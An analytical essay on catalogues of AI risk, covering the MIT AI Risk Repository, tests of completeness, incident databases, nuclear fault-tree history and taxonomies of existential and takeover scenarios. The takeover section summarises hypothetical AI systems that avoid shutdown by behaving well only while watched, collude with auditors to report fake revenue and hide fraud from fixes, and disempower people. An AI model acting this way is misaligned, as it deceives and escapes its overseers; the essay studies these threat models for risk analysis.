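The fourth version seems to be the latest, and the paper published in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026 uses its figures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, still gives the older count of more than 1,600 risks on its "About Us" page. The approximate increases announced in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) add up to about 1,870 entries, and the "~200" for the fourth version is hard to reconcile with a third version that already had more than 1,600.

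Much of the growth came from a few long documents. The first 43 documents averaged about 18 entries each, while the nine added in April 2025 contributed roughly 600, or about 67 each. The number of entries has more than doubled while the number of subdomains has risen by one, but this does not by itself show that the list of subdomains is complete.

The new subdomain is multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) still listed 23 subdomains that December. The next version added a report on these risks by Hammond and colleagues. The report distinguishes agents that fail to coordinate despite sharing a goal, agents that come into conflict, and agents that collude against people's wishes. In one of its examples, driving models trained on American and Indian customs for yielding to emergency vehicles blocked the road in 77.5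 per cent of scenarios, although they shared the goal of clearing it.

### How much each document covers

In the first release, the average document mentioned 34 per cent of the 23 subdomains, and the most comprehensive mentioned about 70 per cent. *The AI risk repository* now reports a median of 8 out of 24 subdomains (33 per cent) and a maximum of 20 (83 per cent). The most comprehensive document, by Gipiškis and colleagues, omits only unequal performance across groups, pollution of the information ecosystem, devaluation of human effort, and AI welfare. Coverage of the seven broader domains is higher, with the average document covering 67 per cent of them.

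The compilers conclude that existing taxonomies are generally partial and may leave significant gaps in risk assessment. This is a useful warning to a company that adopts one published list as its checklist. But some documents cover few subdomains because their subject is narrow, rather than because the writers overlooked something. Hammond and colleagues cover one of the 24 subdomains because they set out to write about multi-agent risks, and Coghlan and Parker set out to write about animals. Including such specialised documents lowers the typical coverage.

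The two subdomains that stand out as neglected are AI welfare and rights, which appears in 3 per cent of documents, and multi-agent risks, which appears in 7 per cent. The compilers recommend that future taxonomies consider both. The multi-agent figure is probably too low. The team added all five documents with a multi-agent code in 2025, in the third version or later. Critch and Russell's paper was in the first version and lacks the code, even though the 2010 flash crash is one of its examples. Yampolskiy's paper also lacks it, despite his example of AIs that are safe individually but not together. The most likely explanation is that the team did not recode the older documents after adding the subdomain.

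### The auditors' criticism

The most direct criticism comes from Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes the repository as rigorous and a natural reference point, but hard to use in an audit because it lists equivalent risks from different sources separately and has too many entries for an auditor planning a test. The paper also criticises the repository for mixing mechanisms such as "dataset bias", harms such as "discriminatory outcomes" and root causes such as "lack of diversity in development teams". An auditor would measure a harm, probe a mechanism and recommend a change to a root cause, but a flat list does not indicate which entries are which.

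The same objection applies to the repository's own subdomains. Environmental harm is a harm, but governance failure and competitive dynamics are causes, and dangerous capabilities are a hazard. The paper describes the domain taxonomy in one place as covering "consequent harms" and in another, more accurately, as covering hazards and harms.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues care most about measurement. An entry in the repository names a risk without saying how to test for it. They illustrate this gap with published results on whether an early version of GPT-4 leaked personal data. The testers included a person's email address in the text given to the model and checked whether the model revealed it. It never did when the text contained no example of such a leak, but it revealed the address in 51 per cent of trials after one example and 84 per cent after three. Averaging the three results would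 have hidden how sharply the rate rose after a single example.

They also separate this kind of leak from one in which a model repeats personal data memorised in training. Their worst severity rating starts at a 60 per cent leak rate for data the user typed in and at 30 per cent for memorised data, because users have at least some idea that what they type in is exposed. Both kinds fall under a single subdomain in the repository.

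The example shows convincingly that it takes a lot of work to get from a named risk to a test result. It is weaker evidence that Eticas has solved the problem, because the firm describes its thresholds as a first attempt, keeps most of its test methods private, and has a commercial interest in audits. The test also covers only one step of a causal pathway. Even a leak rate of 84 per cent does not indicate how many people would try to extract an address or what harm its owner would suffer.

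Galdon Clavell and colleagues accept that the repository's faults are "the cost of comprehensiveness" in a review of other people's taxonomies. Slattery's team had already acknowledged that they gave up some precision for breadth and did not record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. They said they wanted to create a common frame of reference, so they kept each source's wording instead of imposing their own. Most entries had only one coder, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. The closest thing to such a test is probably Rao and colleagues' comparison of a language model with the human coders, but that used only the seven domains.

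Some of the uses the team proposes are harder to reconcile with these limitations. The team recommends the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, which seems reasonable, since a checklist only has to prompt people to think. But it also suggests that organisations can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain, and a company could write a paragraph about privacy without running a test like the one above. The team calls for research on likelihood, severity and remedies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now has related projects in which experts prioritise the risks and researchers classify real incidents and map governance documents.

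## What it would mean for a catalogue to be complete

A company that has worked through all 24 subdomains of the MIT repository may still want to know whether it has missed anything. The answer depends on which of at least three standards of completeness it uses.

- Exhaustive categories: every case falls into some category.
- Coverage of the literature: the catalogue includes every risk that somebody has already described.
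- Coverage of the world: the catalogue includes every way in which AI could actually produce the harm in question.

Critch and Russell's tree has exhaustive categories. The MIT compilers aim to cover the literature, or at least general-purpose risk frameworks in English. For safety, it matters most that a catalogue covers the dangers that exist, because a danger can hurt people whether or not anyone has written about it.

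A catalogue can meet one of these standards and fail the next. Sorting the harms from medical chatbots into "wrong dose" and "everything else" is exhaustive, but it doesn't name other dangers that the literature already describes, such as a missed emergency. Adding every danger from every paper on medical chatbots would cover the literature, but the list could still omit a danger that no author has thought of. For example, a chatbot might recommend the number of millilitres that was right for a syrup before its manufacturer doubled the strength.

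Coverage of the world also depends on the level of detail. The single entry "AI harms a child" covers all of these cases, while a list that distinguished every drug, age and brand of syrup could never be finished. A sensible level is probably the one at which different entries need different safeguards. The doubled syrup should have its own entry because a chatbot with perfect medical knowledge could still cause the accident, whereas a clearer label might prevent it.

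### The argument from saturation

Researchers who analyse interviews often stop when new interviews no longer produce new themes, a point they call saturation. A similar argument for AI risk catalogues would go like this:

1. Compilers have merged many frameworks, 74 of them in the MIT repository.
2. Recent frameworks have added many entries but almost no categories.
3. If important risks were still missing, some of the recent frameworks would have contained them, and the compilers would have needed new categories.
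4. Therefore little is missing.

The first two premises are true. The nine frameworks that the MIT AI Risk Repository added in December 2025 also cover varied subjects. One is about robots, another about AI systems that carry out scientific experiments, and a third about public chatbots. This variety makes them stronger evidence than nine lists on the same subject would have been.

The third premise is doubtful, partly because authors copy one another. Rao and colleagues found an extreme case among model cards, the documents in which developers describe their AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of about 461,000 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, and in nearly 53,000 of these the developers had left the template's request for information in place. Removing exact duplicates eliminated 96 per cent of the risk sections and left 2,672 cards. Academics also borrow categories, though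 they do not copy text on this scale. Several of the schemes described earlier, including MIT's own, start from Weidinger and colleagues' six areas, so 74 frameworks represent far fewer than 74 independent searches.

Broad categories can also absorb new risks without anyone noticing. Rao and colleagues had a language model sort the developers' risks under two taxonomies. Under MIT's, 44 per cent went to discrimination and toxicity and 37 per cent to failures and limitations of the AI system. DeepMind's taxonomy has no category for such failures, and the risks that did not fit ended up under "representation and toxicity harms", which held more than 62 per cent of the total. DeepMind's taxonomy would appear complete to someone who saw only the second result.

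The MIT taxonomy does the same with physical injury, for which it has no subdomain. Rao and colleagues' example of a system failure is a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers. The same domain includes developers' warnings that a model cannot handle texts longer than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Multi-agent risks, which got their own subdomain only in 2025, are another example.

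Saturation is reasonable evidence that the main topics in the literature have stopped changing quickly, but it doesn't show that the literature covers all the risks AI poses in the world.

### Estimating the gap from two lists

Overlap between lists can give a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. Let *n*₁ be the number of risks on one list, *n*₂ the number on another, *m* the number on both, and *N* the unknown total. If the second compiler found risks independently of the first, the share of the second list that also appears on the first should be about the same as the share of all risks that appears on the first:

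*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*, and so *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one list has 60 risks, another has 50, and 40 appear on both. The first list contains 80 per cent of the second list's risks (40 of 50), so its 60 risks should be about 80 per cent of all risks, which puts the total at about 75. Together the lists contain 70 different risks (60 + 50 − 40), so about five are missing from both.

Now suppose the second compiler copied some entries from the first, which raises the overlap to 48. The true total is still 75.

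| | Independent lists | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| Risks on both lists | 40 | 48 |
| Different risks listed | 70 | 62 |
| Estimated total | 75 | 62.5 |
| Missing, by the estimate | 5 | 0.5 |
| Missing, if the true total is 75 | 5 | 13 |

Copying between lists leaves more risks missing but lowers the estimate of how many are missing. Broad categories also lower the estimate, because an analyst who treats the bear-spray robot and the 128-token limit as the same risk will count more matches. If two lists each have entries in all seven MIT domains and the analyst compares only domains, the formula gives a total of 7 × 7 / 7 = 7, so nothing appears to be missing.

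Shared blind spots are harder to correct for. If there are another 25 risks that neither compiler would have thought of, the true total is 100, but the overlap stays at 40 and the estimate at 75. The formula can also overestimate the total. A list of 60 chatbot risks and a list of 50 robot risks might share only five entries just because their compilers studied different systems, and the formula would then give an estimate of 600.

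### Comparing catalogues with recorded harm

A better check is to compare a catalogue with harm that has actually happened. Rao and colleagues did this for both the developers' model cards and an earlier version of the MIT repository, with 967 entries. For the harms they used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases drawn mostly from the news, which held 869 incidents in January 2025. They sorted all three sources into the seven MIT domains. These are the shares for five of them:

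| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The other two domains, discrimination and system failures, make up about 81 per cent of the developers' risks and 51 per cent of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts have blind spots for malicious use and misinformation.

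"Blind spot" is too strong a term for most of these figures. They show how much attention each subject gets, but one good entry on deepfake fraud is enough for a catalogue to include it, however many entries there are on bias. The gap between 17 and 22 per cent for malicious use is also fairly small, given that news coverage influences which incidents enter the database. And since the language model had to choose from the same seven domains for every incident, the comparison could not have revealed an incident that fit none of them.

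One entry in the database is a deepfake video that scammers used to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. One developer had warned that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces". That warning covers the scam in a sense, but it mentions only a capability, not the scammer, the victim or the payment. Rao and colleagues object that it is too vague to help anyone prevent the scam.

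Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, came closer to testing whether anything was missing. They collected 499 incidents involving generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, from the same database and one other. They started with harms drawn mainly from two earlier taxonomies and added to the list when an incident did not fit. They ended with 41 harms in 12 categories. Only one harm was new, which they call "overburdening ecosystems". Their example is magazines that closed their online submission portals because editors could not keep up with low-quality AI-generated stories.

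Finding only one new harm in 499 incidents suggests that the earlier lists were nearly complete, at least for harms that reach the news, but the test was not fully independent because one of the two main source taxonomies had already been tried out on publicly reported incidents. Li and colleagues also recorded at most two harms for each incident and picked the most severe, so they could have missed a minor new one. Where a report did not make clear whether harm had occurred, they assumed that it had. For example, when a chatbot had persuaded somebody to have a dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong.

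The list of causes needed much more work than the list of harms. Li and colleagues started from a taxonomy of engineering failures, but many of the incidents came from how people used the systems, so they had to add causes such as malicious use and undisclosed use. Failures in use appeared 301 times in their data, compared with 118 for development and evaluation, 112 for design and 9 for release. The original taxonomy was never meant to cover users, so the gap is not a fault in it, but it shows that a nearly complete list of harms can go with a very incomplete list of their causes.

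### Harms without a precedent

A catalogue is incomplete if any recorded incident fits none of its entries. Even a catalogue that covers every recorded incident may be incomplete, because a harm enters the records only after it has happened and somebody has noticed it, connected it with AI and reported it.

Some harms that already exist fail these conditions. Both of Li and colleagues' databases define an incident as a single event, so a gradual loss of critical thinking among people who rely on chatbots would probably never appear in either. Companies have little reason to publish faults they find in testing, and students and employees who use AI against the rules tend to hide it. These gaps make the 4 per cent figure for socioeconomic and environmental harm hard to interpret. Rao and colleagues defend researchers' greater interest in such harms as forward-looking, since slow harms are hard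 to trace and seldom make the news. That may be true, but the figures would be the same if researchers were exaggerating these harms.

Better reporting would help with those harms, but not with harms that have never occurred. A system that does not yet exist has no incidents, and human extinction could never appear in a database. The records can also mislead people who treat the past as a guide to the size or type of harm to expect. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a chapter on how people judge risk, describes research from 1962 on people who lived on flood plains. They tended not to worry about losses greater than those from the worst flood they had recently experienced.

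The short history of AI incidents may already include a similar change. Li and colleagues compare their results on generative AI incidents with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. In the earlier analysis, most of the harm was not malicious, and nearly all of it fell on the person using the system. In the generative AI incidents, malicious use was the most common cause, and most of the victims had not been using the system. Part of the difference could come from method, since a language model classified the earlier incidents and people classified the later ones. Li and colleagues attribute it to the technology, which seems likely for deepfakes at least. Someone who planned for generative AI using only the older incidents would have focused on protecting users and overlooked most of the victims.

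### The dispute over the Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers could not wait for a series of meltdowns to learn how reactors fail. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke possible accidents down into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve, and combined their probabilities. According to Jackson and colleagues, it was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, the diagrams that link a disaster to the smaller failures behind it. But the estimate left out the risk from any route to meltdown that was missing from the diagrams.

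The commission asked an outside group to review the study. The *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that such diagrams could not be complete "in a mathematical sense". It proposed a more practical standard, which was that analysts should be able to show, with reasonable assurance, that whatever they have left out contributes little to the risk.

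The reviewers doubted that the study met it. They were unconvinced by its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error contributed a negligible amount. They also criticised its treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards that are supposed to be independent. This had happened at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Slovic and colleagues explain that the cables for its safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core.

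Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's estimated probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty. Some of its assumptions were too pessimistic. For example, it gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise, which had helped at Browns Ferry. The reviewers still considered the method sound and wanted the commission to use it more. One of the seven reviewers, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone had already shown.

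Six months later, in March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began with a disturbance in normal operation, continued with a small loss of coolant through a stuck valve, and became serious because the operators misunderstood what was happening. The Reactor Safety Study had already named disturbances, small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to risk. Before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

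So the accident suggests that having the right category may not be enough, but it is poor evidence that the study had left one out. Slovic and colleagues blame the operators' repeated misdiagnoses on inadequate training and a badly designed control room. A plant manager cannot learn from a heading such as "human error" which instrument will confuse the staff, and even a precise warning would not help if nobody acted on it.

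Risk assessment of this kind survived the dispute. In a later document, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission mentioned assessments of the Indian Point, Limerick and Zion plants and reported that more were under way. The commission describes the study as a watershed in its history of the work.

The reviewers' standard is a good one for AI catalogues too, but it is hard to apply. It works best where somebody independently counts the total harm, and no such total exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. By contrast, if hospitals recorded every child who took a wrong dose after a parent consulted a chatbot, and the known pathways explained 95 per cent of the cases, the unknown ones could account for only 5 per cent.

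Engineers can also go through a reactor part by part. Jackson and colleagues argue that analysts can specify and bound the ways nuclear and aerospace systems fail, but can't do this for the most advanced AI systems, because these have so many uses and work in such open-ended surroundings. The contrast is real but somewhat overstated. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had a full list of its parts but, as Slovic and colleagues note, did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls.

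### Do readers notice what is missing?

An experiment suggests that readers of an incomplete catalogue cannot sense its gaps and allow for them, which makes the gaps more damaging. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Some students saw only three of the six, plus "all other problems". Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

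If students who saw a shortened diagram had noticed the omissions, they would have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems". In one version, the researchers removed the starting system, ignition and mischief. Students with the full diagram gave these branches 19.5, 14.4 and 5.1 per cent, and gave "other" 7.8 per cent. With the three branches gone, "other" should therefore have risen to 46.8 per cent, but it reached only 14. The researchers also tried a version without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and repeated the first version with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues give the results:

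| Participants | Branches removed | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The instructions had warned everyone that the main categories probably did not cover all the possibilities. Students whose diagram left out the battery still mostly failed to allow for it, although a flat battery is a well-known problem. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That is a little harsh, since the mechanics' figure was about half of what it should have been and the students' was about a third. Still, the mechanics should have done better given their 15 years of experience repairing cars.

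A second study repeated the result and found that people who saw a shortened diagram also thought failures to start were less likely overall. A catalogue with gaps could therefore make AI seem safer overall, as well as directing attention to the wrong risks. The original paper also found that a branch seemed more important when the researchers split it into two. Similarly, failures of AI systems may seem more important than misinformation because MIT divides them into six subdomains and misinformation into two.

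Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for why people assign too little probability to "other": the missing causes do not come to mind, people file them under one of the remaining branches, or people trust the diagram's source to have included whatever matters. They found that failing to think of the missing causes was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that filing them under other branches added to the problem. Rao and colleagues' misfits ended up under toxicity in a similar way.

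The groups were small, and estimating percentages for car trouble differs from using a catalogue of AI risks. Still, everyone in the experiment was familiar with cars, and gaps should be harder to notice in a subject where even specialists have little experience.

### The share for "other" scenarios

One survey put AI researchers in nearly the same position as the students. In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). The 75 who replied divided 100 per cent of the probability among five scenarios and a sixth option, "other scenarios". Three of the five involve powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, and the other two are war and misuse.

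"Other" received 25 per cent on average, more than any of the named scenarios, which averaged between 15 and 18 per cent. Its median was 20 per cent, compared with 10 to 12.5 per cent for the rest. These shares are conditional on a catastrophe occurring. For a researcher who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 4 per cent, a 25 per cent share for "other" would mean a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe from something not on the list.

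The respondents disagreed widely and reported low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey also had some faults, and Clarke and colleagues advise caution about the results. The scenarios were not clearly mutually exclusive. The definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" also included catastrophes that better AI would have prevented, such as a nuclear war in a world that had failed to develop such AI. Clarke and colleagues had intended this but agreed that the instructions should have made it clear.

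The 25 per cent also overstates how much the list had missed. Some respondents described their scenarios, and at least a few of these were explicitly variants of the five. Whether a variant counts as missing depends on the level of detail. It probably deserves its own entry if it would need a different safeguard, but probably not if it only changes which company builds the dangerous system.

The car experiment gives a reason to suspect the opposite error, because people who see a short list tend to assign too little probability to whatever is not on it. The mechanics' results suggest that expertise only partly corrects this. The two errors may not cancel out, and the survey does not show which is larger, so the 25 per cent is best read as a sign that these researchers did not consider the five scenarios complete.

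Most of the "other" scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up at the time, so someone who merged every published framework in 2020 would have missed them.

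## Catalogues of existential scenarios

The researchers in the 2021 survey divided their probabilities among scenarios, whereas most of the catalogues described so far consist of categories. A scenario adds an order of events and an end state to a category. For example, in an invented scenario for "AI race", one of Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources of catastrophe, two rival countries put AI systems in charge of their armed drones, a border incident starts a battle that neither government can stop, and the war ruins the harvest on both sides. The order of events shows where someone could intervene, for instance by requiring an officer to approve each attack. The end state is two ruined countries, which would be terrible but would not be an existential catastrophe unless further events made it one.

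### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three end states that such a story could reach:

- Human extinction: no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse: people may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- Permanent human disempowerment: people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it.

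Evidence that AI can cause severe disruption does not establish that it could cause extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent human disempowerment. If a cyberattack by an AI system cut off a continent's electricity for a month, that would show that AI can do enormous damage. But extinction would require a further mechanism that killed everyone, including people who live far from any power grid. Collapse would require a reason why the survivors could never rebuild, and even centuries of decline would not be enough if recovery remained possible. Disempowerment would require a reason why people could not take back the decisions they had handed over.

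Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want separate support for each step in a causal pathway. In a pathway that involves disaster, an AI-related hazard has serious effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and efforts to preserve or rebuild what matters also fail. Disempowerment can happen without a disaster if people transfer important decisions to AI systems, their influence erodes, and the means of restoring it disappear.

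An estimate of existential risk has to include both routes. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI and *E* be any of the three end states. Then:

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E*, given *C*) + P(*E* without *C*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, that 2 per cent of such catastrophes would lead to one of the end states, and that the chance of reaching an end state without a catastrophe is 1 per cent. The total chance of reaching an end state is then 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 per cent. An analyst who considered only catastrophes would miss most of this risk. Treating every catastrophe as existential would raise the first term from 0.2 to 10 per cent, fifty times too high.

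Permanence is the hardest thing to support. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society's failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that it never will. Nobody could observe permanence directly, so the case for it has to rest on what the survivors lack, such as knowledge or the ability to organise. This is a sensible standard for judging claims about existential catastrophe, though a government would also have good reason to prevent a disaster that killed a hundred million people but allowed recovery.

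Disempowerment also involves a value judgement. If AI systems ran the world forever as most people wanted, people would disagree about whether this was a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that somebody has to decide which forms of influence matter, and they leave open how influence should be distributed among people.

### Takeover scenarios

In a takeover scenario, AI systems with goals that people would not endorse end up making the most important decisions about the future. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios* (2021) summarises Clarke and Martin's comparison of seven such scenarios. They compared them mainly by how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or several take over, and what is wrong with the systems' goals.

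Suppose a police force trains an AI system to reduce reported crime. The system may learn exactly that goal and discourage victims from reporting crimes. Researchers call this outer misalignment, because the people who set the objective chose badly. The system may instead learn a different goal, such as avoiding shutdown, and do good police work only while people can still switch it off. Researchers call this inner misalignment.

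| Scenario | AI progress | Systems in control | Misalignment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden | One | Outer or inner | A system rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes control |
| Flash economy | Sudden | Several | Outer | AI-run industries use up farmland, water and oxygen |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Gradual | Many | Outer | People may survive but lose most of their control |
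| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | Outer | Systems make the world look good to people, then kill or disempower them |
| Production web | Gradual | Many | Outer | The same as the flash economy, but more slowly |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Gradual | Many | Inner | Systems that seek influence take control during a crisis |
| Soft takeoff | Gradual | One | Outer or inner | One system outgrows its rivals and defeats all opposition |

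Takeover scenarios differ in their end states and in when it becomes too late to act. In "brain in a box", the point of no return comes once the AI system has rapidly improved itself, perhaps before most people have heard of it. "What failure looks like", by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two scenarios. Part 2 includes a recognisable moment of danger, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, but Part 1 does not, so a government waiting for a clear signal might never get one.

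Clarke and Martin then examined what each scenario assumes about the human decisions it depends on, the pressure to deploy AI despite the danger, the power of the systems involved, and how well people can correct misbehaviour through small fixes. In "Another (outer) alignment failure story", for instance, a factory's AI colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist, and people discover the fraud and install better checks. The scenario assumes that such fixes only lead systems to hide fraud better, creating false confidence while the systems become more powerful. Someone who thinks the fixes would keep working, and so prevent a takeover, can reject the scenario without disputing how capable AI will become.

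*Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), by Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, sorts threat models of misaligned AI by the technical cause of the catastrophe and the path that leads to it. The causes include specification gaming, in which a system exploits a badly specified objective, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behaviour in new situations. These correspond roughly to outer and inner misalignment. The companion *Threat Model Literature Review* places a well-known report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in a category that combines both causes with a path through power-seeking.

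Separating cause from path is useful because they require different work. An engineer might prevent specification gaming with a better objective, while someone worried about power-seeking might restrict what a system can control, regardless of where its goals came from. But Kenton and colleagues covered only misaligned AI, and they judged the threat models by how well they helped researchers choose alignment projects. Neither their work nor Clarke and Martin's comparison covered war or deliberate misuse.

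*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that most discussion neglects the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions interact and gradually push society past critical thresholds. For example, AI-generated fraud might weaken trust in banks, automated propaganda might paralyse a parliament, and a cyberattack that the country could once have survived might then bring down its government. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is instead an abrupt event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence.

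The distinction between decisive and accumulative differs from the one between sudden and gradual in Clarke and Martin's comparison. "Soft takeoff" involves gradual progress but ends with one system defeating everyone else, so it is closer to the decisive type. The accumulative type does not require any AI system to seek power. Its weak point is the final step, because the fall of one government is far from being a permanent loss for humanity.

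### Scenarios of mass killing and of survival

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider only events that kill all or almost all humans, which they call omnicide. They wanted to answer people who hear warnings about extinction and ask, "But how?" Their first question is whether anybody intended to kill. If so, the next is who. This produces five categories, and they tell one story for each:

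| Who intended to kill | Story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over the economy, farmland goes to solar panels, and people starve |
| States | Automated drone fleets retaliate against each other until the war is global |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one company releases a pathogen |
| Individuals | A group that wants humanity dead rehearses its attack in simulated worlds |
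| AI systems | AI systems win a war, build an economy that needs no people, and use the remaining humans as raw material |

Like Critch and Russell's tree, this one covers every case within its scope by construction. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first that matches, but this rule can be hard to apply. In the fifth story, a large part of humanity dies in a war between people who accept rule by AI and people who reject it. Critch and Tsimerman count an intention to kill some people as the cause of an omnicide if it leads to the death of almost everyone. So the story belongs in the last category only if the war did not lead to the later extermination.

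Critch and Tsimerman exclude extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, and a permanent dictatorship that killed few people would not qualify either. "Almost all" also falls short of extinction as Sienicki and Sienicki define it, since a few million survivors might recover. And a single story doesn't cover every pathway in its category. A treaty banning automated retaliation would block the drone story, but states could still start an omnicidal war in some other way.

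*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) classifies the ways in which humanity could survive. It starts with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. AI might never become so powerful, because of technical barriers or because people ban the research. Or powerful AI might not destroy humanity, because its goals are compatible with human survival or because people can detect and disable dangerous systems.

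These survival stories work like layers of protection, and a disaster happens only if all of them fail. Cappelen and colleagues say little about how AI would destroy humanity, whether by a virus, weapons or economic change, so their scheme is a poor guide to warning signs. But it is a good way to compare policies. For example, relying on a ban requires international agreements, while relying on oversight requires tests that a deceptive system cannot pass. The scheme may miss some survival stories. If powerful AI systems had conflicting goals and kept one another in check, humanity might survive without having aligned or controlled them.

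### The 2026 review of 95 scenarios

The schemes above cover different sets of scenarios and seldom refer to the same end state. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, began a systematic review of such work with the research group MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute. The motive, according to the Observatory's *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment*, is that researchers often talk past one another because each has a different catastrophe in mind and does not say which. One may fear a single system that improves itself, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom have described, while another expects people to lose influence gradually. The first might want strict controls on a few laboratories, but these could do little to prevent a gradual loss of influence.

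*Solving the Right Problem*, a project page from the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, explains how the reviewers chose documents. They searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to keep AI under control, and asked experts to suggest anything missing. To be included, a document had to propose or substantially develop either a threat model of existential risk, including its causal mechanisms, or a scheme for classifying such models. The reviewers excluded documents that only cited other people's threat models or that discussed remedies while taking the threat for granted. They registered their full criteria in advance, which makes it harder to adjust them to suit the results.

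These criteria address mechanism more directly than those of the MIT repository, which accepts lists with no explanation of how a risk would cause harm. But suggested documents had to be public, with an identifiable author and a stable location, so the review could still miss scenarios that researchers discuss but have not written up, including many of those in the "other" share in the 2021 survey.

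In November 2026 a Russian-language article on a Ukrainian news site, *95 сценариев экзистенциальных рисков, связанных с ИИ* ("95 scenarios of existential risks connected with AI"), reported the results of a review of 3,184 documents. The reviewers kept 58 documents and extracted 95 scenarios of extinction, irreversible collapse or total dystopia, which they sorted into eight families under three broader groups. By comparison, a 2023 review by McLean and colleagues, described in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), found only 16 articles and six categories of risk.

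The article describes the three groups as follows:

| Group | Kinds of scenario | Number given |
|---|---|---|
| AI gains control of the future | One uncontrolled system dominates; several AI systems coordinate; people gradually hand over authority | 60 |
| Some people gain power through AI | Totalitarian rule; extreme inequality as AI displaces workers | 1 |
| AI increases people's power to destroy | Dangerous technologies; automated war | 3 |

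These numbers add up to 64, not 95, and the article describes seven kinds of scenario, not eight. The figure for the second group is almost certainly wrong, since a single scenario could not fill two families. The totals are consistent with the aims on the project page, but the breakdown is too unreliable to quote as a finding.

The middle group also raises a question about end states, because "total dystopia" is not quite the same as permanent disempowerment. Under a permanent dictatorship, a few people would still have enormous influence over the future, so whether humanity had lost its influence would depend on whether theirs counts as humanity's. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition does not settle this, but the review's definition clearly includes such a regime.

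The review's most useful product is probably the chain of events it gives for each family. Peter Slattery, who led the work on the MIT repository and co-authored the review, says the chains will let experts judge how realistic each step is, compare their views and notice early signs of danger. Two people who disagree about extinction may find they agree about most of a chain and differ on one step.

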